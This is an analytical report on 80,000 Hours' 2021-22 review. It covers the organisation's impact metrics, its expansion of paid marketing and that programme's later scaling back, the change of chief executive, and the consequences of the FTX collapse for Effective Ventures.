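# 80,000 Hours' review of 2021 and 2022: paid marketing, a new chief executive and the collapse of FTX

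## What the review reported and how its impact was measured

80,000 Hours is a London-based non-profit that researches which careers do the most good and helps people move into them. Ben Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded it in 2011 and named it after the approximate number of hours in a working life. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and is one of the most common ways people join the movement. In its early years it strongly emphasised earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. From about 2015 it shifted its focus to jobs that directly address the problems it considers most pressing, and it now ranks risks from advanced AI first.

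80,000 Hours was legally a project of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the US, until April 2025. The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022 harmed both charities. US prosecutors then indicted FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, whom 80,000 Hours had presented to its readers as a good example of earning to give.

### One document for two years

80,000 Hours published its review of 2021 and 2022 on 8 March 2023, as a short summary on its website with a link to a longer document. Its Effective Altruism Forum account, 80000_Hours (2023), posted the summary there as *80,000 Hours two-year review*, and several staff members answered questions below it. Much of the detail on how the organisation judges its own impact comes from those answers. The list in 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews* goes from November 2020 to the two-year review, with no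 separate review of 2022.

The longer document was 14 pages plus appendices, compared with 42 pages for the 2020 review and 109 for the 2019 one. 80,000 Hours (2020) said in its announcement of the 2019 review that it included a cost-effectiveness analysis, predictions for the coming year and evaluations of each programme. Brenton Mayer, who had run impact evaluation until late 2022 and was interim chief executive when the two-year review came out, described the new document as much less in-depth.

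Vaidehi Agarwalla, a forum reader, asked why no review of 2021 had appeared, given how much the 2020 review had changed the organisation's view of its own impact. Mayer replied that these reviews "just take a really long time", and that merging two years had saved hundreds of hours of staff time. In 2021 the staff had done only a small internal review, which did not address major strategic questions, and they had not raised funds that year. He regretted not publishing a blog post about the decision. Merging the reviews saved time, but it left outsiders without a public review for 22 months, while the staff grew by 78 per cent.

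80,000 Hours' next review, published in September 2025 and covering 2023 to mid-2025, was also minimal. The organisation conceded that the short format made the account more positive than it would otherwise have been.

### The growth figures

In 2022 80,000 Hours ran four programmes: a website of career advice, a podcast of long interviews, a job board that lists selected vacancies, and one-on-one calls with an adviser. It reported that use of the podcast, job board and calls had grown two- to threefold since 2020, while use of the website fell in 2021 and recovered in 2022 as marketing spending rose. Over the same two years the core staff grew from 14 to 25 full-time equivalents (FTE).

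The 2025 review contains tables that go back to 2020, which makes a check possible.

| Measure | 2020 | 2022 | Growth by these figures | Growth stated in the two-year review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast listening hours | 128,881 | 275,194 | 2.1-fold | 2-fold |
| Clicks on job-board vacancies | 146,532 | 431,602 | 2.9-fold | 3-fold |
| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 5.0-fold | 3-fold |

The claims about the podcast and job board are sound. Clicks on the job board rose mostly because the number of vacancies published increased from 1,820 to 4,317. Clicks per vacancy rose less, from about 81 to about 100.

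The call figures do not match, possibly because staff counted different things. The claim in the two-year review covered "one-on-one team calls", while the later table covers only advising calls. The one-on-one team was formed by merging advising with headhunting, the service that finds candidates for employers, and 80,000 Hours paused headhunting in January 2021. Growth would come out at threefold if the 2020 baseline included about 190 headhunting calls, but that is a guess. 80,000 Hours also warned, in a note to the 2025 tables, that some figures differ from earlier reviews because its tracking had changed. The later baseline of 284 looks plausible, because 80,000 Hours had expected to advise 200 to 300 people in 2020. The gap remains unexplained, but it hardly suggests exaggeration, because 80,000 Hours claimed less growth than its later figures imply.

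The extra volume did not seem to make the advice calls worse. Users rated their usefulness at 5.91 out of 7 in 2020 and 5.88 in 2022, while applications for advice rose from 909 to 5,663.

### From engagement to changed careers

Arden Koehler, who led the website team, called engagement time "only a very rough proxy" for what 80,000 Hours wants, which is to help solve pressing problems. A person can listen to a hundred hours of interviews and keep the same job. The job board gives some idea of the gap between engagement and impact. In 2024 users clicked on vacancies 961,519 times, and 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had landed a job or other opportunity that they found there. It thinks the true number of placements could be up to three times as high, which would still be only about one for every 2,300 clicks. A placement also does good only if the person would not have got the position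 anyway and if the new work does more good than whatever they would have done instead.

The organisation relied heavily on a 2022 user survey for evidence on careers. Of the 2,138 respondents, 1,021 said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact and 26 said it had reduced it, commonly citing demoralisation and career choices that suited them poorly. Staff identified 266 of the 1,021 as having made a "criteria-based plan change", which required that they had taken a different job or graduate course and saw at least a 30 per cent chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. After reading the answers, staff rated 19 of these cases as most impressive and another 69 as moderately impressive. The remaining two-thirds fell below both grades.

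Under the 30 per cent threshold, someone who thinks they would probably have made the same move anyway can still count as a plan change. If all 266 people were exactly at the threshold and judged their odds correctly, 80,000 Hours would have caused about 80 of the changes. It would have caused all 266 if everyone was instead certain that they would not have made the move otherwise. The headline count is therefore an upper limit, even assuming people know what they would otherwise have done.

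Who answered matters as well. 80,000 Hours invited anyone who had ever used its services, for good or ill, and made every question optional. But the methods of distribution, which 80,000 Hours set out in a summary of the results for the Centre for Effective Altruism (another organisation in the movement), favoured people with a success to report. Besides the newsletter, podcast and social-media advertisements, staff emailed everyone they had advised, people with a plan change already on file, and people they had listed in an internal "wins" channel. Team leads wrote personally to people whom their programmes had influenced. Staff also emailed some rejected applicants and people who had given feedback, including negative feedback, so the sample was not only friends. Still, the share of respondents who reported a benefit cannot stand for the share of users who got one. (A coding error also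 hid some questions from part of the audience.)

The survey is more reliable as a count of successes, because many people who were helped never fill in a form, and it makes sense to follow up with those already known. 80,000 Hours had tracked 604 plan changes by the end of 2022 and guessed that the true number was closer to 2,000.

The organisation stopped updating its popular career guide in 2019, in favour of articles it thought more accurate and better suited to its audience. Yet among people who discovered 80,000 Hours in 2021 or 2022 and had a criteria-based plan change, more than a quarter named the old guide as an influence. Koehler said these results had made staff think they might have underrated the guide.

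### The earlier overestimate

80,000 Hours already knew how misleading people's accounts of their own careers could be. Its previous system scored each plan change and added up the scores, and some of the largest scores in the 2018 review turned out to be too high. *Our mistakes*, the page on which 80,000 Hours listed its errors until early 2023, attributes the discovery to Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). She went back to some of the people behind the top plan changes and asked in more detail what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Several described a much smaller role for it than the review had claimed.

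Staff then re-examined their records, and five of the changes in the highest band failed the stricter standard. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organisation's effect on the tracked changes by a factor of two. The staff concluded that they had been most over-optimistic about people with existing ties to effective altruism, because the movement often helps such people change career in other ways. This concern also applies to the 2022 survey, in which 61 per cent of respondents had already heard of effective altruism when they first came across 80,000 Hours, and 59 per cent said the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced their career plans.

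The repair work in 2019 produced two measures. The first was the criteria-based plan change, which was quick to assess and fairly consistent between assessors. The second was a much deeper study of the few changes that seemed to account for most of the value. Staff use this study to derive a figure in DIPYs.

### What a DIPY is and what is wrong with it

A DIPY, or discounted, impact-adjusted peak year, is roughly the value that a promising person produces in one year of the most productive decades of their career, discounted for how far in the future that year is. 80,000 Hours set the size of the unit by naming reference positions, including a postdoctoral post on a top problem area at one of the world's 30 best universities, and a machine-learning doctorate at a top-three university with the aim of working on AI safety or policy. To estimate how many DIPYs the organisation added, staff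 build case studies of the most important plan changes and ask what else influenced each person.

This makes the unit depend on a particular view of the world. Someone who doubts that AI safety research reduces the danger would value that doctorate at zero or less, and better interviewing would not reduce the disagreement.

Mayer called the DIPY the closest he had come to a single measure of impact, but listed many reasons not to rely on it. It lags events by years and takes hundreds of hours to compile. The judgement calls are hard for outsiders to assess, and assessors disagree with one another and with their own earlier ratings. Most cases rely on 80,000 Hours' own staff questioning the people they helped, who may want to please them. The case studies are confidential. The total also covers only a small fraction of the organisation's effects and leaves out side effects on other people.

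Those side effects matter for an organisation with so much influence over a movement. In October 2022 Arden Koehler, in *Request for input*, asked members how 80,000 Hours had changed the community's direction, for better or worse. David Reinstein answered that it had pushed aside causes not concerned with the long-term future. Counting plan changes would not show whether he was right.

For 2018 and 2019, the staff had estimated that each FTE yielded 6.5 DIPYs on the website, 4.1 on the podcast, 3.8 in advising, 2.9 on the job board and 2.5 in headhunting. They labelled the figures "not robust". EdoArad, commenting on the 2020 review, suggested a useful benchmark. If 80,000 Hours employees could produce about one DIPY a year in another job, anything above one is a gain. All five programmes exceed that benchmark, and would even if the estimates were again twice the true values, though headhunting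 would only narrowly. 80,000 Hours paused headhunting partly because it yielded less than advising.

Those estimates were the best available measure of impact, but they don't cover 2021 or 2022 because staff had last analysed the case studies in 2020. The evidence of growth in use was more recent and well documented. Mayer said he instead weighed several kinds of evidence together, including surveys by Open Philanthropy and surveys of the effective altruism community. The community survey does not depend on 80,000 Hours' own questioning, but it reaches only people who stayed around the movement. In its 2024 edition, 34 per cent of respondents named the organisation among the largest influences on their ability to do good. Employers are another source of evidence. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports on a survey of 91 organisations. Among the 45 with usable answers, about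 a fifth of top candidates had come through the job board.

### Less impact per staff member

Cost-effectiveness was declining. Todd (2021), in *80,000 Hours Nov 2020 annual review*, had already judged that 2018 and 2019 each produced fewer plan changes than 2017, despite a higher budget. His leading explanation was that rapid growth in readership between 2015 and 2017 had reached a new audience and used up the easiest gains. He expected plan changes per FTE to hold steady or fall moderately after that.

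In 2023 Mayer confirmed that the organisation thought cost-effectiveness per FTE had fallen, but could not say by how much. Total impact could still have risen, because staff grew from 14 to 25 and the total would have fallen only if impact per person had dropped by more than 44 per cent. 80,000 Hours published no estimate that would show whether total impact rose or fell. Staff had made what Mayer called a "scrappy internal update" of the earlier analysis, but had not agreed on figures they were confident in.

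He gave three reasons for not continuing. Donors and prospective staff tended either to give such analyses little weight or to do their own, little had changed since 2020, and it took a long time to settle on figures fit to publish. The second reason is partly circular, since one thing that had not changed was the set of case studies, which nobody had repeated.

Cost per hour of engagement is a cruder indicator. In a comment on *80,000 Hours review*, the forum announcement of the next review (80000_Hours, 2025), the reader Vasco Grilo divided total costs by total engagement hours and got $14.9 an hour for 2022 and $18.0 for 2024. The hours leave out advising and the job board, which also cost money, so the ratio doesn't measure value, but it moved the same way as Mayer's guess. That guess excluded marketing, which Mayer thought was significantly less cost-effective per dollar than the rest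 of the work, though not necessarily per member of staff.

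## The paid-marketing expansion and what it bought

The marketing that Mayer left out of his estimate was almost entirely new. 80,000 Hours spent about $120,000 on it in 2021 and $2.65m in 2022. The 2022 figure was 40 per cent of the total costs it later reported for that year.

### From one recruit to a separate programme

80,000 Hours first tried to do more outreach in 2020 by moving an existing employee into the role, but this didn't succeed and the employee left the role. In mid-2021 it decided to recruit someone full-time, and Bella Forristal started in mid-January 2022. Most of what outsiders know about the programme's first year comes from her forum post, *80,000 Hours has been putting much more resources into growing our audience* (Bella and 80000_Hours, 2023).

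Forristal began with small pilots. By May the newsletter was on course to gain subscribers at four times its earlier yearly rate, and 80,000 Hours decided to scale up. She was the only marketer for nearly all of 2022. A second joined at the end of November and a third in February 2023.

Marketing became a programme within the website team and raised its own funds, because it used money so differently from the rest of the organisation. Open Philanthropy's *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2022)* records a grant of $3m in June 2022 and another of $2.4m in October 2023. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds grants Open Philanthropy recommends, also lists *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2023)*, for $2.49m, and *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)*, for $2.7m. The four grants total about $10.6m.

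The case for spending started from 80,000 Hours' record. If its advice already moved people into better careers at a reasonable cost, more people should see it. 80,000 Hours was also the largest single source of new members for effective altruism, so anyone who wanted the movement to grow had a reason to want it to reach more people. Forristal added that marketers can tell fairly quickly whether an advertisement brings in subscribers, and change course if it doesn't, and that buying advertisements takes little staff time per dollar. Her internal calculations suggested the work was cost-effective, but she did not publish them.

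The quick feedback covers only the first step. People who change career because of 80,000 Hours take about two years on average from first hearing of it, so in early 2023 there was little evidence of the expansion's effect on careers. Forristal pointed to a small set of social-media advertisements from 2017. Eighteen months after they ran, 70 people who had discovered 80,000 Hours through them said their career plans had changed in some way as a result, and at least one had moved into a career that staff were especially excited about. So advertising could work, but the question these people answered was much looser than the test for a criteria-based plan change, and Forristal didn't say how much the experiment cost.

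### What the money reached

Of the 2022 budget, $1.04m went to free books, $910,000 to sponsored mentions by YouTubers, podcasters and newsletter writers, and $338,000 to digital advertisements. Forristal's post does not itemise the remaining $360,000 or so. Sponsorships were the largest source of growth, and one brought in about 18,000 subscribers. In its 2022 user survey, 80,000 Hours also found that mentions by Ali Abdaal, Tim Ferriss and Tom Scott were among the most common "other" answers to a question about how people had first heard of effective altruism. The digital advertisements ran on Facebook, Instagram, Google search and YouTube, and were mostly aimed at students and graduates of leading English-speaking universities.

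Much of this activity aimed to increase newsletter sign-ups. Sign-ups are easy to count, and subscribers spend about twice as much recorded time on the website as other visitors. Jakub Kraus, a forum reader, objected that this may be because keen readers are more likely to subscribe. Forristal agreed that this explained some of the difference, but thought the newsletter also led people to read more, because use of a page jumps when the newsletter links to it.

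The newsletter gained 167,000 subscribers in 2022, up from 30,000 in 2021. The website had 1.98m visitors in the last quarter of 2022, more than in any previous quarter. Effective altruism was getting unusual press attention at the time, but Forristal said she was confident, based on internal data, that outreach had caused the growth.

Dividing the whole budget by the year's sign-ups gives about $16 per new subscriber, but some of those people would have come anyway. Dividing the extra $2.53m by the extra 137,000 sign-ups gives about $18, but this still includes sign-ups that came from better prompts, which staff had added to the site in late 2021. On the other hand, both figures leave out other benefits of the spending. Some of the money promoted the podcast and advice calls, and a free book may be worth something even if its reader never opens the newsletter.

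The sign-up figure also does not subtract people who left the list. By 80,000 Hours' later count, the list grew from 170,725 to 279,037 during 2022, a net gain of 108,000, so about 59,000 addresses must have dropped off. Each net new subscriber therefore cost about $24. The list had also lost many subscribers in 2021, when it shrank by 8,600 despite the 30,000 sign-ups. The totals do not separate people who came through marketing from older subscribers, so they do not show which group was leaving.

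80,000 Hours sent out 45,026 books at a cost of about $23 each. Subscribers could choose between *Doing Good Better*, *The Precipice* and 80,000 Hours' own book, which accounted for more than half of the orders. When the forum reader Madhav Malhotra asked why the giveaway cost more than the advertisements, Forristal replied that she thought most of the books' value came from people reading them, rather than from attracting subscribers, and that people are more likely to read a printed book that arrives in the post than a free download. In a survey of recipients, 89 per cent said they had read at least some of their book and 38 per cent said they had read all of it. If 38 per cent of all recipients finished their book, each finished book cost about $61. The true figure is probably higher, because people who read the book are more likely to answer a survey about it, and Forristal told readers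 to adjust the percentages down.

### Why engagement rose less than spending

| Year | Website visits | Engagement hours | Minutes per visit | Newsletter subscribers at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,451,562 | 108,737 | 1.9 | 179,337 |
| 2021 | 2,835,435 | 86,822 | 1.8 | 170,725 |
| 2022 | 4,585,338 | 119,649 | 1.6 | 279,037 |
| 2023 | 5,996,843 | 153,164 | 1.5 | 428,532 |
| 2024 | 6,610,707 | 157,239 | 1.4 | 562,535 |

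These figures come from the 2025 review, except for minutes per visit, which is hours divided by visits. In 2022 visits rose by 62 per cent and engagement hours by 38 per cent, which left hours only 10 per cent above their 2020 level. If the existing audience read as much as it had in 2021, the 1.75 million additional visits averaged 1.1 minutes.

When the two-year review came out, Cillian Crosson commented on 80,000 Hours' forum summary that marketing spending had grown roughly tenfold, even excluding the free books, while engagement hours had grown by only 10 to 40 per cent, depending on the starting year. He wondered whether each new reader cost more than the last, whether subscribers were reading the emails instead of the website, or whether the effect would come later.

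Forristal's main answer was that most of the money was spent in the second half of 2022. Engagement in those months was 59 per cent higher than in the same months of 2021 and 50 per cent higher than in the same months of 2020. The visitor figures fit this, since the last quarter's 1.98m visitors must account for at least 43 per cent of the year's visits if the two counts are comparable.

She also called 2020 an unfair baseline, because traffic had spiked early in the pandemic, when 80,000 Hours had material on Covid-19 and many other sites did not. Her half-year figures support this. Engagement fell by 20 per cent over the whole of 2021 but by only 6 per cent in the second half, so it must have fallen by much more than 20 per cent in the first half (about 31 per cent, if the hours in 2021 were evenly spread). Arden Koehler added that one viral article on Covid-19 had hidden an earlier loss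 of readers, which began when her team sidelined the career guide in 2019. Her team was also short of staff in 2021 and published little. The person who wrote its two most popular pieces of 2020 had moved to the podcast, and two other senior people had left.

These points explain why the comparison with 2020 looks so poor, but not why spending increased so much more than engagement even in the second half of 2022. Forristal explained that partly by "inclination", meaning how likely a new reader is to eventually change career in line with the advice. Nearly all her measures suggested that people who came through marketing were significantly less inclined than people who had found 80,000 Hours in other ways. Her internal calculations allowed for this, and she still thought the work worthwhile as long as enough inclined people came too. The short additional visits are consistent with lower inclination,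 though a person might glance at the site, order a book and change jobs three years later.

Forristal also expected a lag between people's first contact and serious reading, but later data suggest that this lag seems to be a minor part of the explanation. The newsletter list doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, while annual website hours rose by 31 per cent. Nearly all of that rise came in 2023, when a new edition of the career guide also drew readers. In 2024, with marketing spending at about $3m, hours rose by 3 per cent. If the people who arrived in 2022 had only needed time before reading seriously, hours should have risen more within two years. Forristal did warn that website engagement tends to decline by default, as articles age and search engines rank them lower, and this could have hidden part of the effect.

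Her point about books is harder to judge because the website figures leave out time spent reading them. She estimated that the giveaway had produced at least tens of thousands of hours of reading, possibly more than 100,000. 80,000 Hours later published a total for 2022 that includes books. Subtracting podcast and website hours leaves about 51,000 for books, video and audio articles combined, well below her upper figure. However, according to a footnote, the total excludes most engagement time from paid marketing, and it is unclear whether free books count as paid marketing. Leaving books out of the website figures is a serious omission, because even 50,000 hours of reading would equal two-fifths of the website's total for the year.

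The same footnote casts doubt on the decline in minutes per visit. Part of that decline would be an artefact if the website hours also exclude people who came through advertisements while the visits include them. This seems unlikely for 2022, because 80,000 Hours linked that year's 38 per cent rise to more marketing. The footnote does weaken Vasco Grilo's cost-per-hour figures, since the costs include marketing but the hours leave out much of the time it produced.

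### The risks of a larger audience

In her post, Forristal also discussed how the campaign could do harm. Effective altruism might grow so fast that it lost what was distinctive about it, or attract more people than it had useful work for, which would demoralise them. She thought it was more likely to grow far too slowly, but said this was not obvious. Repeated advertisements might annoy people and put them off the ideas. She could cap how often someone saw an advertisement on one platform, but not across all of them. She also worried that people who met the ideas in a form that did not suit them might resist a better version later, which she called "idea inoculation".

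Her last concern was that the campaign would make the movement more uniform. The audiences most likely to sign up resembled its existing members, and many of the most successful placements were on science and productivity channels with mostly male audiences. She had given some weight to diversity when choosing whom to sponsor, but had not put it above the number of new readers. A commenter called MHR described how this could reinforce itself. If the movement looks homogeneous to outsiders, people who do not fit the pattern stay away, and recruiters then focus on the groups that respond best.

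Another commenter, Peter Wildeford, asked how she would know if any of this was happening. She replied that she could use surveys of the community and of 80,000 Hours' users to track growth and demographics. Annoyance was the hardest to detect, because people who leave in irritation rarely explain why. She had surveyed people about one set of very frequent advertisements, but did not trust the small, biased sample.

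### The 2025 reversal and its partial undoing

In spring 2025, 80,000 Hours still planned to expand. Its job advertisement *80 000 hours is hiring for an engagement specialist*, which closed on 11 May, described sponsorships and digital advertisements as the organisation's most effective channels. It suggested that a successful recruit might spend more than $5m over the next couple of years. It also said that engagement time had grown 6.5-fold since the investment began in 2022. The figures published that September show much less growth, with website and podcast hours each slightly less than doubling between 2021 and 2024. The 6.5-fold figure may include time people spent watching the advertisements and sponsored segments, but the job advertisement does not explain it.

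In its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours reported that it had spent $4.8m on social-media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships in the two and a half years since the end of 2022, or about $1.9m a year. That was roughly 50% more than it had spent on the same channels in 2022. Results had on average met or exceeded expectations, but an internal analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that the advertisements were "not attracting particularly promising users as cost effectively as we would like". Both findings can be true if the expectations were mostly about volume.

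80,000 Hours therefore planned to cut annual marketing spending from about $3m to about $1m and put more effort into content that people find and share without paid promotion, starting with video. It kept the book giveaway, which the analysis gave no reason to cut. At the 2022 price, the 32,312 books it sent out in 2024 would cost about $750,000, most of the reduced budget.

The review does not explain how the analysts defined a promising user, what they had hoped to pay for one, or whether they compared advertisements with sponsorships. 80,000 Hours' director of growth, a role Forristal had held in spring 2025, gave a little more detail around the end of that year. Commenting on *EA orgs overhire comms and underhire growth*, a forum post by a digital marketer who thought the movement neglected paid channels, the director gave three reasons for not investing more. The team had little capacity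 to run campaigns, having spent hundreds of hours in 2024 trying to hire someone without success. Feedback on career changes was slow. Evidence also suggested that digital marketing was perhaps less likely than other channels to find the people who would most value the advice.

The first two reasons concern the original case for paid marketing. Marketers could quickly see whether an advertisement produced sign-ups, but had to wait years to learn whether it changed careers. Each dollar needed little staff time, but a team of two could still spend only so much well. The third reason is the inclination problem that Forristal had described in 2023, so the analysis seems to have changed only the estimate of its size.

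In its update for late 2025, 80,000 Hours named reduced marketing as the main cause of slower newsletter growth and fewer website visits, which confirmed that the spending had increased its reach. Meanwhile, video had brought in far more attention. The first long film on its new YouTube channel, about a scenario for the near future of AI, drew 5.1 million views, and engagement hours for 2025 were already more than double the 2024 total by the time of that year's review. 80,000 Hours cautioned that the podcast's growing YouTube audience might be less engaged than its listeners elsewhere, so the same question about inclination may apply to larger video audiences.

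The move away from paid channels did not last as announced. In May 2026 80,000 Hours' *[Closed] Open position* (2026) sought a marketer to run digital advertising, and gave the marketing team's yearly budget as around $2m, twice the planned level. The team was again using digital advertisements and sponsoring YouTube channels, including Kurzgesagt and Veritasium, and aimed to "scale quickly over the next few years". The job advertisement gives no reason for the change and does not mention the 2025 analysis. It reports that nearly 60 per cent of people who joined effective altruism now call 80,000 Hours important to their involvement, a share that has grown every year since 2019. The rise began three years before the marketing programme, so marketing cannot explain all of it.

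The stated goal has also changed. In its strategy document, 80,000 Hours (2026) asks its growth team for long-run "impact-adjusted engagement", which should give more weight to readers likely to act on the advice. The same document argues that serving one more person outside the target audience costs almost nothing on the website or in video. That holds for people who arrive on their own, but when 80,000 Hours pays to attract readers, it also pays for those outside that audience. The new recruit's duties include checking whether advertising platforms' reported results match what users go on to do.

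## Ben Todd's departure and the leadership gap after FTX

In May 2022, after ten years leading 80,000 Hours, Ben Todd handed over the job of chief executive to Howie Lempel, his chief of staff. The organisation decided to scale up marketing the same month. FTX collapsed six months later, and within days Lempel was working on the crisis at Effective Ventures. He did not return to the job, and 80,000 Hours had interim leadership until January 2024.

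### Why Todd left

80,000 Hours told readers about the handover in *Leadership change at 80,000 Hours*, through short notes from Todd and Lempel. Todd wrote that after a decade he had become "less excited" about overseeing several parts of its operations. He had asked the board to look into it, and the board recommended Lempel as the best person to lead a larger organisation. Todd became president, with no set duties. He hoped to advise on strategy, write, help with outreach and explore other projects in effective altruism. Lempel was already doing parts of the chief executive's job, so they expected to complete the transfer in about a month. Lempel did not expect major changes of direction.

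Todd gave a fuller account in a June 2022 interview with his colleague Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast. 80,000 Hours published it only in late 2023, as *Benjamin Todd on the history of 80,000 Hours*. Todd said he had been gradually losing motivation since about 2017. He most enjoyed writing and spreading ideas, and for most of the organisation's history he had done two jobs, one as chief executive and the other as head of product and author of its central articles. Management took more of his time as the staff grew. By mid-2022 there were almost 30 staff and four programmes, each with a head who worked almost like a "mini CEO". He thought the organisation now needed someone who wanted management to be their main job.

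Some of Todd's reasons were more personal. 80,000 Hours had moved to California for a time, and he was much less happy there. He said the move had used up some of his "sacrifice capital", apparently meaning his willingness to give things up for the job. The lack of growth in the website's readership also wore him down, and he wanted more variety after ten years of the same work.

Todd was talking with an old colleague in a friendly conversation, so he might not have mentioned any disagreement behind the change. But he gave these reasons five months before FTX failed, so he cannot have devised them to explain away a departure caused by the crisis. He has since gone back to writing, and wrote the new career guide that Penguin Random House was due to publish in May 2026.

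### How a donor's bankruptcy took away the chief executive

80,000 Hours had its own name, staff and leader, but it was legally part of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed about a dozen projects with a combined budget of over $100m. If one project accepted money that later led to a legal claim, the claim would be against the charity and threaten all of its projects.

Effective Ventures had very little management of its own to deal with such a claim. Neither of its charities had a chief executive, and the heads of the projects reported directly to boards of volunteers. Zach Robinson, who took charge of the American charity in January 2023, later described the state of both in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*. The only in-house lawyer had started in July 2022 and covered the projects operating in Britain, while the American charity had no full-time in-house lawyer. In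 2022 some projects, which Robinson does not name, had spent money that the FTX Foundation, the exchange's charitable arm, had promised but not yet paid, so in effect they were spending general funds that nobody had allocated to them.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Two Effective Ventures trustees had to withdraw from decisions about FTX because of their ties to it. Nick Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and sat on both Effective Ventures boards. MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, sat on the British board and was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, which made grants for the foundation. Based on the board membership Effective Ventures gave in January 2023, their withdrawal left three of the five British trustees and two of the three US trustees to handle the matter.

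The remaining trustees became much more involved in day-to-day operations, and soon decided they needed executives to handle them. Lempel took leave from 80,000 Hours and became interim chief executive of the British charity in mid-November. He had spent two years at Yale's law school and had worked on white-collar crime at the Manhattan District Attorney's office, which must have made him an obvious choice. In December Brenton Mayer, until then director of internal systems, became interim head of 80,000 Hours. Effective Ventures did not announce Lempel's new role until January, and apologised for the delay.

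The crisis also took up the time of staff who stayed. 80,000 Hours said in the two-year review that it was spending substantially more time coordinating with management across the group. In the last two months of 2022, staff at every project needed central approval to say anything publicly about FTX. Lawyers had advised that public statements carried serious legal risk, and a careless remark by someone at one project could have harmed all the others. Effective Ventures relaxed the rule considerably in February 2023, though staff still needed approval to discuss its relationship with FTX.

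### The inquiry, the settlement and the donations

The British charity reported the situation to the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, on 19 November 2022. At the time, it held £3.3m and $300,000 from FTX and related entities. The regulator opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December and published its findings on 22 May 2024.

The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) is largely favourable about the trustees' response to the collapse. They acted quickly, set the FTX money aside and obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency, which protects a charity from committing a money-laundering offence when it handles funds that may be criminal. The inquiry found no evidence that conflicts of interest over the FTX money went unmanaged or that any trustee acted against the charity's interests.

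The inquiry was more critical of how the charity had worked before. Two trustees also held roles at FTX's philanthropic bodies, so it was unclear at any given time whom they were acting for. New trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022, a month before the bankruptcy, and nobody received formal training on the subject. The charity had financial procedures but did not follow them or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The inquiry also looked at a past safeguarding incident that involved a former trustee and was unconnected with FTX. Robinson says that Effective Ventures acted on its own initiative in making all the reforms the regulator mentioned.

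Effective Ventures settled with the FTX bankruptcy estate before the inquiry ended. Its *EV updates*, from December 2023, put the total at $26,786,503, equal to everything the British and American charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity's share was $4,246,503, leaving about $22.5m for the American one. All the money had either come from FTX or been set aside for the settlement with the donor's agreement, so no donation made for 80,000 Hours' own work went to the settlement without the donor's knowledge.

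The same announcement reported on an investigation that Effective Ventures had commissioned from the law firm Mintz. The firm interviewed dozens of people, read tens of thousands of documents and messages, and found nothing to suggest that any employee, trustee or project leader had known of the fraud. This and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees. Effective Ventures has not published the details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders cannot check the finding. The finding also covers only whether people knew of the fraud, not whether they had been too ready to trust or promote the person committing it.

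Little of the money at issue seems to have gone to 80,000 Hours itself. Its *Our donors* page lists between £100,000 and £400,000 from Bankman-Fried personally, all before 2017, and between £50,000 and £100,000 from his trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2018 and 2019. Together these gifts make up at most 1.6 per cent of the roughly £30.9m that 80,000 Hours had received by May 2024, and they came well before 2022, the year on which the settlement was based. The page has no entry for FTX or its foundation, but it leaves out gifts of £25,000 or less and keeps some donors anonymous, so it cannot completely rule out other FTX-linked money. On these figures, though, 80,000 Hours lost its chief executive mainly because of money given to other projects.

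### The plans for 2023 and what came of them

80,000 Hours published ambitious plans for 2023 while Mayer was in charge. The website version of the summary listed a plan to hire 12 people, or roughly 50 per cent more staff, while the forum version listed 11, or about 45 per cent more. The two versions also give different budgets.

| Budget, excluding marketing | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion budget, forum, as first published | $12m | $17m |
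| Expansion budget, forum, amended 29 March 2023 | $10m | $15.5m |
| Baseline budget, website | $8.8m | $13.7m |
| Approximate spending | $6m | $7.4m |

80,000 Hours wrote in the website version that it was keen to raise money above its baseline, so the baseline was presumably its ordinary plan and the expansion budget was what it would spend if donors gave more. That would explain why the forum figures are higher, but not why the larger budget came with fewer hires. The amendment, made three weeks after publication, cut the 2023 figure by $2m and the 2024 figure by $1.5m. 80,000 Hours said only that the new figures were its latest provisional ones.

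Spending did not reach even the baseline. 80,000 Hours released the Todd interview while it was looking for a new chief executive. In closing remarks to the interview in late 2023, Wiblin said the organisation would spend about $6m that year, plus $3m on marketing. The $6m was about a third below the baseline. The table's figure for 2024 is the total cost of $10.38m in the 2025 review, less about $3m for marketing, and is little more than half the baseline. Spending excluding marketing still grew quickly, from about $4m in 2022.

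80,000 Hours probably fell short of its planned staff growth in 2023. Wiblin expected the year to average 27 primary staff, plus contractors equal to six more. The core team had numbered 25 at the end of 2022, so if it grew steadily, an average of 27 means about 29 by the end of 2023, a gain of four. The true figure could be higher if most people joined late in the year, or if "primary staff" and "core team" do not mean quite the same thing, but a gain of 11 or 12 looks unlikely. The 2025 review shows a rise of almost ten, from 24.1 FTE in 2022 to 33.96 in 2023, which would nearly meet the plan, but these figures include contractors and a share of the operations staff at Effective Ventures. They also measure work done over a whole year, so someone who joined in late 2022 adds little to the first number and a full unit to the second.

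During the interim period, the organisation published the second edition of its career guide. It also restarted headhunting in 2023, as planned, and carried out 98 searches that year. Advice calls did not grow as Todd had hoped. In June 2022 he had imagined 3,000 or even 5,000 a year once the audience had tripled, but there were 1,317 in 2024, slightly fewer than in 2022.

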